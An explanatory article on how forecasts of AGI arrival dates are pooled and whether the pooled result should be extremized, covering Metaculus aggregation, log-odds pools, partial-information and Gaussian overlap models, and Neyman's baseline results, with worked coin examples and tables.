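# Partial-information models and whether to extremize pooled AGI forecasts

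## What do pooling and extremizing mean for AGI date forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a skilled human can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely, so researchers and forecasting platforms often combine many of them into one pooled forecast, which may be a single probability or a distribution over dates. Different pooling methods can give quite different results from the same forecasts. Some researchers also extremize the pooled forecast, which means moving it further from a baseline, usually 50%. It is disputed whether AGI forecasts should be extremized, because the usual argument for doing so assumes that forecasters know different things.

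### The form of an AGI date forecast

A forecaster can give the probability of AGI by a certain year, for example 30% by the end of 2035, or a cumulative distribution, which is a curve showing the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. The curve never falls over time, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never come. Each deadline probability is one point on the forecaster's curve. The arithmetic of pooling is easiest to follow one deadline at a time.

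Many of the AGI dates in the news come from Metaculus, an online platform where people register forecasts without staking money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, an introduction to the platform, lists the AGI date question among the platform's most cited. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had drawn 1,674 forecasters. Their pooled curve crossed 25% on 9 January 2026, 50% on 19 April 2027 (the median) and 75% on 5 June 2030, and it put 2.3% on dates after 2200. The curve is skewed towards later dates, with the upper quartile about three years after the median and the lower quartile only fifteen months before it. Forecasters revise these figures all the time, and they are included here only to show the format of the forecast.

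Pooling AGI date forecasts makes sense only among answers to the same question, because each question defines AGI in its own way. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 under a loose definition may not disagree with one who expects it in 2045 under a strict definition. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system that applies to many problems, and excludes a bundle of specialized sub-systems. It resolves on a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

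### Odds, log-odds and three ways to pool

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p/(1−p))

Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it (−0.85 at 30%) and positive above it (+0.85 at 70%). The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near certainty. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

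Statisticians like this scale because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's natural logarithm to the log-odds, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69, whatever the forecaster's starting odds.

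Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 5%, 50% and 60% for AGI by the end of 2035. These numbers are invented and are far enough apart to make the differences between the pools visible.

| Pool | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (5% + 50% + 60%) / 3 | 38.3% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | log-odds: (−2.94 + 0 + 0.41) / 3 = −0.85 | 30% |

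The last pool is named after an equivalent calculation, which multiplies the three odds (1/19, 1 and 1.5), takes the cube root (about 0.43) and converts the result back into a probability.

The pools differ most in how they treat an outlier. If the first forecaster drops from 5% to 1%, the median doesn't change and the mean of probabilities falls by just over a point, to 37%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 20%. That sensitivity helps if the forecaster has strong evidence and hurts if they are careless. At exactly 0%, the log-odds would be minus infinity, and that one forecast would pull the whole pool to 0%. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which keeps every forecast within about 6.9 of zero on the log-odds scale.

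The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update before or after pooling, provided they agree on the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose all three forecasters read the same report and agree that its likelihood ratio is 2. Each adds 0.69 to their log-odds, so the average rises by the same amount and the pool goes from 30% to 46%. Applying the ratio directly to the old pooled forecast also gives 46%. The mean of probabilities lacks this property. The three updated forecasts average 50%, whereas updating the old average of 38.3% gives 55%.

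The geometric mean is not right for every purpose. If the probabilities come from models with rival assumptions, exactly one of which is true (say, that current methods lead to AGI or that they do not), the correct way to combine them is an arithmetic mean, with each model weighted by the probability that its assumption is true. The median has no comparable theory behind it, but it is robust to extreme forecasts, which is useful on a platform open to anyone.

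Pooled forecasts, like individual ones, are calibrated when events given probability p happen in a proportion p of cases. Metaculus claims that its pooled forecasts are calibrated, so that roughly 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being very informative. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten will be calibrated if they forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning.

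### The extremizing formula

Extremizing starts from the geometric mean of odds and stretches it:

new log-odds = d × mean log-odds

The number d is the extremizing factor. A value above 1 moves the pooled forecast away from 50%, a value below 1 moves it towards 50% (anti-extremizing), and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The three invented forecasts have mean log-odds of −0.85, which is a pooled probability of 30%. With d = 1.5, the log-odds become −1.27, which gives odds of 0.28 and a probability of 21.9%.

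| Pooled forecast | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 1.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 10% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 39.6% | 30% | 21.9% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 78.1% | 84.5% |

The formula multiplies the pool's log-odds by d, so its baseline is 50%, where log-odds are zero. A pool at exactly 50% does not move, whatever the value of d. At d = 1.5, the 10% forecast falls by 6.4 percentage points and the 30% forecast by 8.1. The 10% forecast falls further in proportion, by almost two thirds compared with about a quarter, which matters to users who care about the ratio of risks.

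A researcher can apply the same stretch to another pool after converting it to log-odds. With d = 1.5, the mean of probabilities in the example falls from 38.3% to 32.9%, and the median stays at 50%. The three pools spanned twenty percentage points before any extremizing, while d = 1.5 shifts the geometric mean by only eight. The forecasts in this example are extremely scattered, however. When forecasts are close together, the choice of pool matters much less, and can matter less than the choice of d.

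### How Metaculus pools and displays its forecasts

Metaculus's Community Prediction is a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. According to its FAQ, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. The weights are proportional to e^√n, where n is the rank, so with 1,674 standing forecasts, the newest 55 or so would carry half of the weight.

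Other rules govern which forecasts enter the pool. Metaculus leaves bots out by default. It hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasts do not sway later ones. A forecast lapses if its author does not renew it within a tenth of the question's lifetime, unless the author has chosen another interval. On a question that runs from 2020 to 2200, a tenth is eighteen years, so in practice the pool relies on its weights to discount stale forecasts. The pool can also move when someone withdraws, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%, which drops to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws.

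On a date question, each forecaster draws a curve using up to five adjustable bell-shaped components. The question page shows the community's median date, its 25th and 75th percentiles, and the probability beyond any open end of the range. Users can switch between the density, which shows where the probability is concentrated, and the cumulative curve. The FAQ describes the pool as a median but doesn't give a separate rule for merging whole curves, which someone would need to recompute an AGI forecast from the individual answers.

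No step in this procedure extremizes. Metaculus used to publish a second pool that did, the Metaculus Prediction. In an older post, Metaculus described it as weighting people by their past performance and extremizing to compensate for systematic biases in human judgment. This rationale is that forecasters are too timid, which could be true even if they all had the same evidence. Metaculus deprecated the pool in November 2024. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. That difference is small, and because the two pools also used different weights, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of extremizing.

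### The dispute over AGI forecasts

The main argument for setting d above 1 is that a plain average understates what the group knows when its members hold different information. AGI forecasters appear to share much of their information, since they read many of the same essays, compute models and trend charts. If a chart has already moved every forecast in the pool, extremizing with d = 1.5 counts it one and a half times.

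A pooler who has only the list of forecasts cannot tell how much evidence the forecasters share. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on pooling forecasts that change over time, names the mean, the median and the extremized mean as tools for this situation. A pooler who can also measure how the forecasters' information differs, or how good each forecaster is, has far more options, typically some form of weighting.

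The usual way around this ignorance is to choose the d that would have scored best on past questions of the same kind. This isn't possible for AGI, because no AGI question has resolved in a way that would let anyone fit d directly. Some deadlines have passed, including the one in a play-money market that asked *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but until AGI arrives, an expired deadline can only count as a No. If the pooled forecasts on such questions were below 50%, every increase in d would have improved their scores, and the best-fitting d would be infinite. If they were above 50%, the fit would push d down without limit. AGI's arrival would settle every remaining deadline question under that definition at once, but the answers would all depend on a single date, and one event is a poor basis for estimating d.

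A fair number of other AI questions have resolved. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* collected 259 of them and used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. That result concerns the direction of the community's errors, whereas the extremizing factor d corrects a pooled forecast that is too close to its baseline, whether above or below it. A factor fitted to questions like these could still be used for AGI forecasts, provided that forecasters' evidence overlaps about as much on a benchmark score due next year as it does on the arrival of AGI.

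## Why can an average of good forecasts be too cautious?

The average of two forecasts can be too close to 50% even when both forecasters make perfect use of what they know. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a simple example. A basket holds two coins, a fair one and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each give the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees the coin land heads once. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds that the coin is two-headed go from 1 to 2, and both forecasters correctly say 2/3.

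If both watched the same flip, they share one piece of evidence and the pooled forecast should be 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the coin, it landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the pooled forecast should be 4/5. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3 in both cases. The extremizing factor d should be 1 for a single flip and 2 for separate flips, because two independent heads double the log-odds from 0.69 to 1.39. You can't tell from the forecasts alone which factor is right. Ten forecasters who each saw a separate head would need d = 10, which raises the pooled forecast from 67% to 99.9%.

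### Averages of calibrated forecasts

The problem also arises when the forecasters disagree. Suppose they watch separate flips, and someone repeats the exercise many times. A forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and says 0.

| Flips | Share of all cases | Forecasts | Average | Coin is two-headed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 5/8 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 of these cases |
| One head, one tail | 1/4 | 2/3 and 0 | 1/3 | none |
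| Two tails | 1/8 | 0 and 0 | 0 | none |

Both forecasters are calibrated, so when one of them says 2/3, the coin is two-headed two thirds of the time. Their average is miscalibrated because it is too close to 50% in two cases. When it is 2/3, the coin is two-headed 80% of the time, and when it is 1/3, the coin is never two-headed.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and less sharp than it should be, meaning that it stays too far from 0 and 1. They concluded that the average needs recalibrating even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

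The size of the error depends on how much the forecasters disagree. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, is one of several works to warn that an average of probability forecasts may become more underconfident as the forecasts become more diverse. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) puts the size of the error at twice the average disagreement. For probabilities, the disagreement on one question is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. In the coin example, it is 1/9 when the flips differ and zero otherwise, which averages 0.028 over all cases. If the average's probabilities were right, its long-run Brier score would be 0.194. Its actual score is 0.139, which is better by 0.056, or twice the average disagreement. The factor of two arises because averaging reduces the actual squared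 error by the amount of the disagreement, and also moves the forecast towards the middle, which raises the error implied by the forecast itself by the same amount.

Other kinds of average have the same problem. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) proved that a pool cannot make full use of calibrated forecasts if it lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecast whenever the forecasters disagree. The proof assumes that each forecaster has a finite amount of information, as every real forecaster does. The result covers trimmed means, the geometric mean of odds and, in nearly all realistic cases, the median. Satopää gives the example of two doctors, one of whom has seen a patient's MRI scan and the other a blood test. Each gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. A doctor who had seen both results would be more confident, but any average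 of the two forecasts is still 0.9.

This proof doesn't establish how far to move the average, or away from which probability. Satopää showed, however, that the arithmetic mean is too close to the probability everyone would give without any evidence. That probability is 50% in the coin example but can differ elsewhere, which is the subject of the next section.

### Forecasts as partial information

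The partial-information framework makes the reasoning behind these examples precise. Satopää and colleagues define each forecast as an expected value:

pᵢ = E(outcome | information used by forecaster i)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is a probability. All the forecasters use the same probability model, so their forecasts differ only because their information differs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning*, an account of the framework for general readers, describes one person who knows facts A and B and another who knows B and C. A good pooled forecast should reflect all three facts and count B only once.

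Any calibrated forecast fits this definition. It refers to the information a forecaster has used, which may be much less than what they have seen. Satopää and colleagues mention, for example, a forecaster who predicts elections from the economy alone. Two people with the same reading list may therefore have little information overlap if one relies on compute trends and the other on surveys of researchers.

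The common probability model is a stronger assumption. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Partial Information Framework*, acknowledge that it does not allow for people who interpret the same evidence differently. They note that each forecaster could in principle have a separate probability model, but that hardly anyone could find out what those models are. Two AGI forecasters who draw opposite conclusions from the same chart therefore fall outside the framework. A pooler who applied it to them anyway would wrongly treat their disagreement as a sign that they had seen different evidence.

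Within the framework, Satopää and colleagues distinguish two targets for pooling. The oracular aggregator is the forecast of someone who has all the information that the forecasters used between them. The revealed aggregator is the best forecast that anyone can make from the forecasts alone. The oracular aggregator usually can't be worked out from the forecasts, because each one is a single number that mixes shared and private evidence.

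Satopää works out the consequence for two experts who forecast a quantity with an expected value of zero. Each expert has one private piece of evidence, and they share a third. The three pieces are independent, and each expert's forecast is the sum of the two pieces they have. If all three are equally informative, the pools weight them as follows.

| Pool | Weight on each private piece | Weight on the shared piece |
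|---|---|---|
| Ideal pool | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recoverable pool | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The plain average gives the shared evidence the right weight but gives the private evidence only half the weight it should have. The pooler can raise the weight on the private pieces only by raising the weight on the shared piece too. The best compromise is to multiply the average by 4/3. This gives the shared evidence a third too much weight, but it reduces the pool's mean squared distance from the ideal pool from 1/2 to 1/3, measured in units of one piece's variance.

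This partly answers the objection that extremizing overcounts a trend chart everyone has seen, since the gain from private evidence can outweigh the harm from overcounting. But the gain shrinks quickly as the share of private evidence falls. If nine tenths of each expert's information were shared, the best multiplier would be only 1.05.

### When plain averaging is right

Many statistical methods start from measurement error. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a person who measures the height of a book several times with a ruler. Some readings are a little too high and others a little too low, and their average is close to the true height. Applied to forecasting, this means that there is one correct forecast, and that each forecaster reports it with a random error. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues write the model on the log-odds scale:

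forecaster's log-odds = correct log-odds + random error

The errors average out to zero, so the pooler should use the mean of the log-odds unchanged. With enough forecasters, the mean will be close to the correct forecast, and extremizing would only move it away. Adding forecasters makes the mean more precise but is never a reason to extremize it.

A contest at a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906 fits this model well. Nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Everyone saw the same ox, so they had much the same information and differed mainly in their mistakes.

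Satopää and colleagues find this model implausible for most forecasts because it assumes that forecasters apply the same procedures to the same data and make many small mistakes. They also object that a one-off event may not have the "true" probability the model requires. The assumption of shared procedures and data is more plausible, though, for forecasters who all extrapolate the same few AI trends.

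Real forecasts probably differ both because forecasters have different information and because they make errors, as Satopää accepts. Averaging reduces the errors but does not combine the information. A partial-information model treats every difference between forecasts as information, so it overfits to the errors. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much of the variation comes from information and how much from error, which we can't tell from one set of forecasts.

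### The Gaussian model

To turn the framework into a formula, Satopää and colleagues specify how the evidence adds up, using a model built on the normal distribution (the bell curve). They represent everything that anyone could know about the event as a pool of very small particles, which are positive if they favour the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if the sum of all the particles is above zero. The main justification for using a normal distribution is that a sum of many small independent parts approximately follows one. The sum has a mean of 0 and, by choice of units, a variance of 1.

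The normal distribution is symmetric, so the total has an even chance of being above zero. A forecaster who has seen no particles therefore gives the event a probability of 50%. Satopää and colleagues chose zero as the threshold because a starting probability of 50% seemed as uninformative as possible and kept the model simple. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues allow other thresholds, which produce other starting probabilities.

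Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the particles. The portion of the pool that they use is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If that sum is X, the particles they have not seen add an unknown amount with a variance of 1−δ, and the probability that the total is above zero is

p = Φ(X / √(1−δ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The inverse of Φ converts a probability into a number called its probit. Like the log-odds, the probit is zero at 50%. A probability of 30% has a probit of −0.52.

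In this model, better-informed forecasters give more extreme forecasts. With δ = 0, the forecast is always 50%. With δ = 0.1, about two thirds of forecasts fall between 37% and 63%. With δ = 0.5, every forecast between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and with δ = 1, the forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is always right. A wide spread in a calibrated person's forecasts over many questions is therefore a sign of knowledge.

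The last part of the model is the information overlap, λ (lambda), which is the proportion of one forecaster's particles that another has also used. In the simplest version, all N forecasters have the same δ and every pair has the same λ. Satopää and colleagues call this somewhat idealized but consider it reasonable when the pooler cannot tell the forecasters apart.

### From overlap to an extremizing factor

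The pooler can convert each forecast back into the sum X that the forecaster saw. The best estimate of the total adds up all N of these sums and divides by (N−1)λ + 1. The divisor is 1 when there is no overlap, so the pooler adds the evidence, and it rises to N when the overlap is complete, so the pooler takes an average. Partial overlap gives a result between the two.

Because this estimate draws on more evidence than one forecaster has, it also leaves less uncertainty about the total, and the pooler has to allow for that as well. Taken together, the two steps amount to multiplying the average probit by

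factor = γ√(1−δ) / √(1−δγ), where γ = N / ((N−1)λ + 1)

The number γ (gamma) is the effective number of forecasters. Ten people whose information overlaps by half have a γ of 1.82, so they count as slightly fewer than two people with no overlap. The square roots account for the reduced uncertainty. The factor serves the same purpose as d but on the probit scale, so the two are not exactly equal.

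The table applies the formula to ten forecasters who each use a tenth of the available information (δ = 0.1) and whose average probit corresponds to 30%. The last column gives the d that produces the same result on the log-odds scale.

| Overlap λ | γ | Factor on the probit scale | Pooled forecast | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 28.1% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 15.9% | 1.97 |
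| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.23 | 1.3% | 5.08 |
| 0 | 10 | infinite | 0% | infinite |

The average is already right if the forecasters' information overlaps completely. If there is no overlap, the ten forecasters hold all the information between them, so their forecasts reveal the outcome with certainty. In practice, people would mostly disagree about amounts of overlap between these extremes. Someone pooling the forecasts who thinks AGI forecasters share nine tenths of their information would barely change the 30%, while someone who thinks they share half would almost halve it.

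The forecast of 1.3% deserves some suspicion even if the model is sound. If δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the average would be at most 30% or at least 70% on only about three questions in a thousand. A pooler who found such an average should first doubt the values of δ and λ.

The number of forecasters has a limited effect on the factor. When δ is small, the factor is close to γ, which can never exceed 1/λ. With an overlap of one half, γ is 1.33 for two forecasters, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. On a Metaculus question with more than 1,600 forecasters, the factor depends almost entirely on the overlap.

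The amount of information each person holds can also matter, but its effect depends on which forecasters share evidence. Suppose any evidence shared by two of the ten forecasters is shared by all ten. With λ = 0.5, each could then hold at most 18% of the pool of information, and the factor would stay between 1.82 and 2.01 for any δ up to that limit. If different pairs share different evidence, δ can be larger and so can the factor.

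The recoverable pool can still fall far short of the ideal one. In the row for λ = 0.5, if the overlap is again common to everyone, each forecaster holds 5% of the information that everyone has and another 5% that no one else has, so the group holds 55%. The recoverable pool is only as informative as a single forecaster who holds 18%. The rest is lost because the pooler sees only the probabilities, not the reasons for them.

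The model leads Satopää and colleagues to expect that a pool will need more extremizing when it has more forecasters, more expertise and more human diversity. It will need less when the forecasters collaborate or share resources, and when the problem is difficult. AGI forecasting is clearly difficult and its forecasters share many resources, which suggests a low extremizing factor, although some of them are experts with information of their own.

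### How often extremizing helps

The formula requires equal δ and λ for everyone, but Satopää and colleagues also proved a result, their Proposition 4.2, that holds for any pattern of overlap within the Gaussian model. They divide the probit of the ideal pool by the average probit of the forecasters. If this ratio is above 1, the ideal pool is on the same side of 50% as the average but further from 50%, so the average needs extremizing. The ratio varies from question to question, following a Cauchy distribution, which is a symmetric curve with very heavy tails. The centre of this curve is never below 1, so the average needs extremizing on at least half of all questions.

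Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) show in the appendix to another version of the paper that the proportion is strictly above one half unless all the forecasters have used the same information. The average of two people's forecasts is too cautious even if they have equal amounts of information, for example if each knows a different tenth of the facts.

The average may need extremizing only slightly more often than not. For ten forecasters with δ = 0.1, whose overlapping information is known to all ten, the average needs extremizing on 63% of questions if λ = 0.5 and on 55% if λ = 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the average and the ideal pool are on opposite sides of 50% on about 30% of questions, and any extremizing on those questions moves the pooled forecast further from the ideal. The proposition therefore supports extremizing slightly as a policy for many questions, but it gives much weaker grounds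 for confidence about a single question such as the date of AGI.

The proof covers only calibrated forecasters. If forecasters are overconfident, their average may already be too far from 50%, however much their information overlaps. The proof also treats the pattern of overlap as fixed, so anyone pooling forecasts still has to find out what that pattern is to know how far to extremize.

Even a correct figure for the overlap may not be enough outside the Gaussian model. Satopää and colleagues describe a world with four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns only whether the state is one of A and B, and the other learns only whether it is one of A and C. These two pieces of information are independent. The table gives three versions of this world, with invented probabilities for the event. The true state is A in all three.

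| Version | Event's probability in A | In B | In C | In D | Each forecaster says | Correct pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Someone who had both pieces of information would know that the state is A and would give the probability in the second column. The starting probability is 50% in every version, and each piece of evidence on its own raises it to 60%. In version 2, the two pieces together raise it much further. In version 3, they lower it to 40%, so even modest extremizing would move the pooled forecast in the wrong direction. The Gaussian model excludes such cases because its particles add up, but evidence about AGI may not always do so. For example, rapid progress in AI and a shortage of electricity might mean something different together than each would suggest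 alone.

### Agreement as a sign of overlap

The Gaussian model is attractive for AGI forecasts because a pooler can estimate δ and λ without any resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues use maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed forecasts most probable. Forecasts far from 50% suggest a high δ, because well-informed people give more extreme forecasts. Forecasts close to one another suggest a high λ, because people who have used the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

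In the example of ten forecasters with an average of 30% and δ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the individual forecasts would be about 4 percentage points if λ were 0.9, 8 points if it were 0.5 and 10 points if it were 0.2. A pooler who saw all ten forecasts between 27% and 33% would conclude that the overlap was high and extremize very little. In this model, close agreement suggests that the forecasters are repeating the same evidence, though people often take it as a reason for greater confidence.

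Agreement between only a few forecasters is weak evidence that their information overlaps. In the coin example, two forecasters who watch the same flip always agree, but two who watch separate flips also agree three times out of four. A larger crowd gives a better measure of how much the forecasts vary, but not of how far shared evidence has moved everyone, because the average on a single question is one observation, however many people contribute to it.

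Forecasts on several related questions help with this, and they let the pooler drop the assumption that everyone has the same δ and λ. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues developed a method that estimates the overlap between each pair of forecasters from two or more questions, again without knowing the outcomes. The number of estimates grows with the square of the number of forecasters. Standard optimization can handle about 45 forecasters, but a crowd of 1,674 would require about 1.4 million estimates, so they devised a different procedure for large groups.

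Both methods treat wide disagreement as a sign of private evidence. AGI forecasts vary a great deal, so fitting this model to them could easily give a low λ and a high extremizing factor. But the same variation would appear if forecasters had interpreted the same material differently or been careless, and in those cases the model would lead to far too much extremizing.

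## From which starting probability should the pool be moved?

The extremizing formula d × mean log-odds moves the pool away from 50%, but the argument for extremizing gives no special reason to use 50%. An average gives private evidence too little weight, so the pool should move away from the probability forecasters would give without private evidence. For AGI by the end of 2035, that baseline depends on the forecasters' prior and on what they have all read.

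### Shared evidence belongs in the baseline

Suppose N forecasters start from the same prior and have all used the same shared evidence. Let c be the log-odds that the prior and the shared evidence support together. Each forecaster also has private evidence, which adds an amount e to their log-odds:

log-odds of forecaster i = c + eᵢ

Assume that the private evidence is conditionally independent, given the outcome and the shared evidence. This means that someone who already knew both could not use one forecaster's private evidence to predict another's. The log-odds given all the evidence are then c plus the sum of the eᵢ. The pooler can't see the eᵢ directly, but each one is a forecaster's log-odds minus c, so they add up to N × (mean log-odds − c). The correct pool is therefore

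pooled log-odds = c + N × (mean log-odds − c)

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives this result for forecasters who share only a prior. The same reasoning applies when they also share evidence, because c can replace the prior.

Someone who instead moves the pool away from the original prior multiplies everything the forecasters have learned since then by N. This gives the private evidence the right weight but counts the shared evidence N times instead of once.

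The basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin shows the size of the mistake. Three forecasters watch one flip together, and then each watches another flip alone. All four flips land heads. Each forecaster has seen two heads, which gives odds of 4 to 1, so each says 80% that the coin is two-headed. Together they have seen four heads, so the correct odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. The formula gives the same answer. The shared head alone gives log-odds of 0.69, the forecasters' mean is 1.39, and 0.69 + 3 × 0.69 is 2.77, the logarithm of 16. Tripling the log-odds from 50% gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, which would be correct if the group had seen six heads.

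In that example, extremizing from 50% at least moves the pool in the right direction. Suppose instead that a bent coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Three forecasters estimate the probability that the coin favours heads, so every head doubles their odds and every tail halves them. They watch two flips together, both tails, and then each sees one head alone. Each now has odds of 1 to 2 and says 33%. But the group has seen three heads and two tails, so the correct odds are 2 to 1 and the pool should be 67%. Tripling the log-odds from 50% moves the pool the wrong way, to 11%. The shared tails alone support 20%, and tripling the pool's distance from 20% in log-odds gives the correct 67%.

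### When the private evidence is correlated

Forecasters can violate conditional independence even if no two of them have seen the same evidence. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each see a different flip land heads today, and each correctly puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3. Doubling the log-odds gives 80%, but the correct pool is 75%. Today's flips are correlated even given tomorrow's result, because they all depend on the coin's unknown bias. If ten people each saw a different flip land heads, the correct pool would be 92%, but multiplying the log-odds by ten would give 99.9%.

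Forecasters' private evidence about AGI is probably correlated. Employees of two AI companies may have seen different unpublished results, but both sets of results depend on whether similar training methods keep working.

Neyman also derives the correct pool for correlated evidence that follows a normal distribution. If the forecasters are equally well informed, and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' private evidence once the outcome is known, the multiplier N becomes

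N / (1 + (N−1)r)

This has the same form as the effective number of forecasters in the Gaussian model, with r in place of the overlap λ. The table shows the results for ten forecasters with a pooled forecast of 30% and a baseline of 20%.

| Correlation r | Multiplier | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 31% |

Few people would accept a forecast of 98% from ten forecasters who average 30%, and they would be right to doubt that r was zero. As in the Gaussian model, adding forecasters can't raise the multiplier above 1/r.

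A large multiplier also magnifies any mistake about the baseline. If the pooler sets c too high, the pool comes out too low by d−1 times the error. With ten independent forecasters, changing the baseline from 20% to 25% cuts the pool from 98% to 80%. With r = 0.5, the same change only cuts it from 40% to 34%. Even a pooler who believed the private evidence was independent would need to know c very precisely to use the full factor of N.

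### How much a known baseline is worth

A result in Neyman's thesis shows how much the pooler loses by not knowing the shared evidence. It extends the example of two experts who each have one private piece of evidence and share a third. Suppose ten experts each have one private piece and all share an eleventh. The pieces are independent and equally informative, and the experts are estimating the sum of all eleven.

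Neyman compares a pool's squared error with that of someone who just quotes the prior and the smaller error of someone who has all the experts' evidence. The score is the proportion of the gap between these two benchmarks that the pool closes.

| What the pooler does | Proportion of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Takes the plain average | 26% |
| Moves the average away from the prior by the best factor, 1.82 | 33% |
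| Knows the shared piece and moves the average away from it by a factor of 10 | 100% |

Neyman proved that no way of combining the forecasts alone does better than 33%, even if the pooler knows exactly how the evidence is distributed among the experts. Choosing the best factor gains seven percentage points over the plain average, and knowing the shared piece gains another 67. Real forecasters make errors and their evidence is correlated, so nobody should expect to close the whole gap, but the example suggests that effort may be better spent on finding the baseline than on refining d.

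### A factor for unknown overlap

A pooler may know the prior but have no idea how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a pool that would do reasonably well whatever the pattern of overlap. Their experts estimate a quantity such as next year's economic growth, and the pooler moves the average away from the prior:

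pool = prior + d × (average − prior)

In their example, growth has averaged 3% in the past, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for an average of 1.3%. They recommend a factor of 1.42 for three experts. Multiplying the average forecast's distance from 3% by that factor lowers the forecast to 0.6%, while multiplying its distance from zero would raise it to 1.9%. Zero is obviously an arbitrary baseline for growth, and 50% can be just as arbitrary for a probability, though it looks more neutral.

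No pool can do well in every possible case. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the tosses match. Each person can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes. Roughly, an expert's evidence must be worth less to people who already have a lot of evidence. More exactly, whenever one expert announces their evidence to everyone, any group of experts must be able to predict any other group's estimate at least as well as before. The two tosses violate this condition. Each person at first knows that the other will say 50%, but once the first person announces their toss, the second knows the answer and the first can't predict the second's estimate.

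Neyman shows that the condition holds whenever the quantity is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, no matter which experts have which pieces. The table gives the proportion of the gap that each method is guaranteed to close under this condition.

| Experts | One expert at random | Average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
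| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

As the number of experts k grows, the guarantee approaches 1.87/k for the average and 2.60/k for the extremized average, while the factor rises towards √3, or about 1.73. Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no method can guarantee more than 2/k without knowing the prior. A pooler who knows the prior can therefore get a better worst-case guarantee than any method that doesn't use it.

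These guarantees become very weak in a large crowd. For the 1,674 forecasters on the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, they would be 0.11% of the gap for the average and 0.16% for the extremized average. Actual performance could be far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

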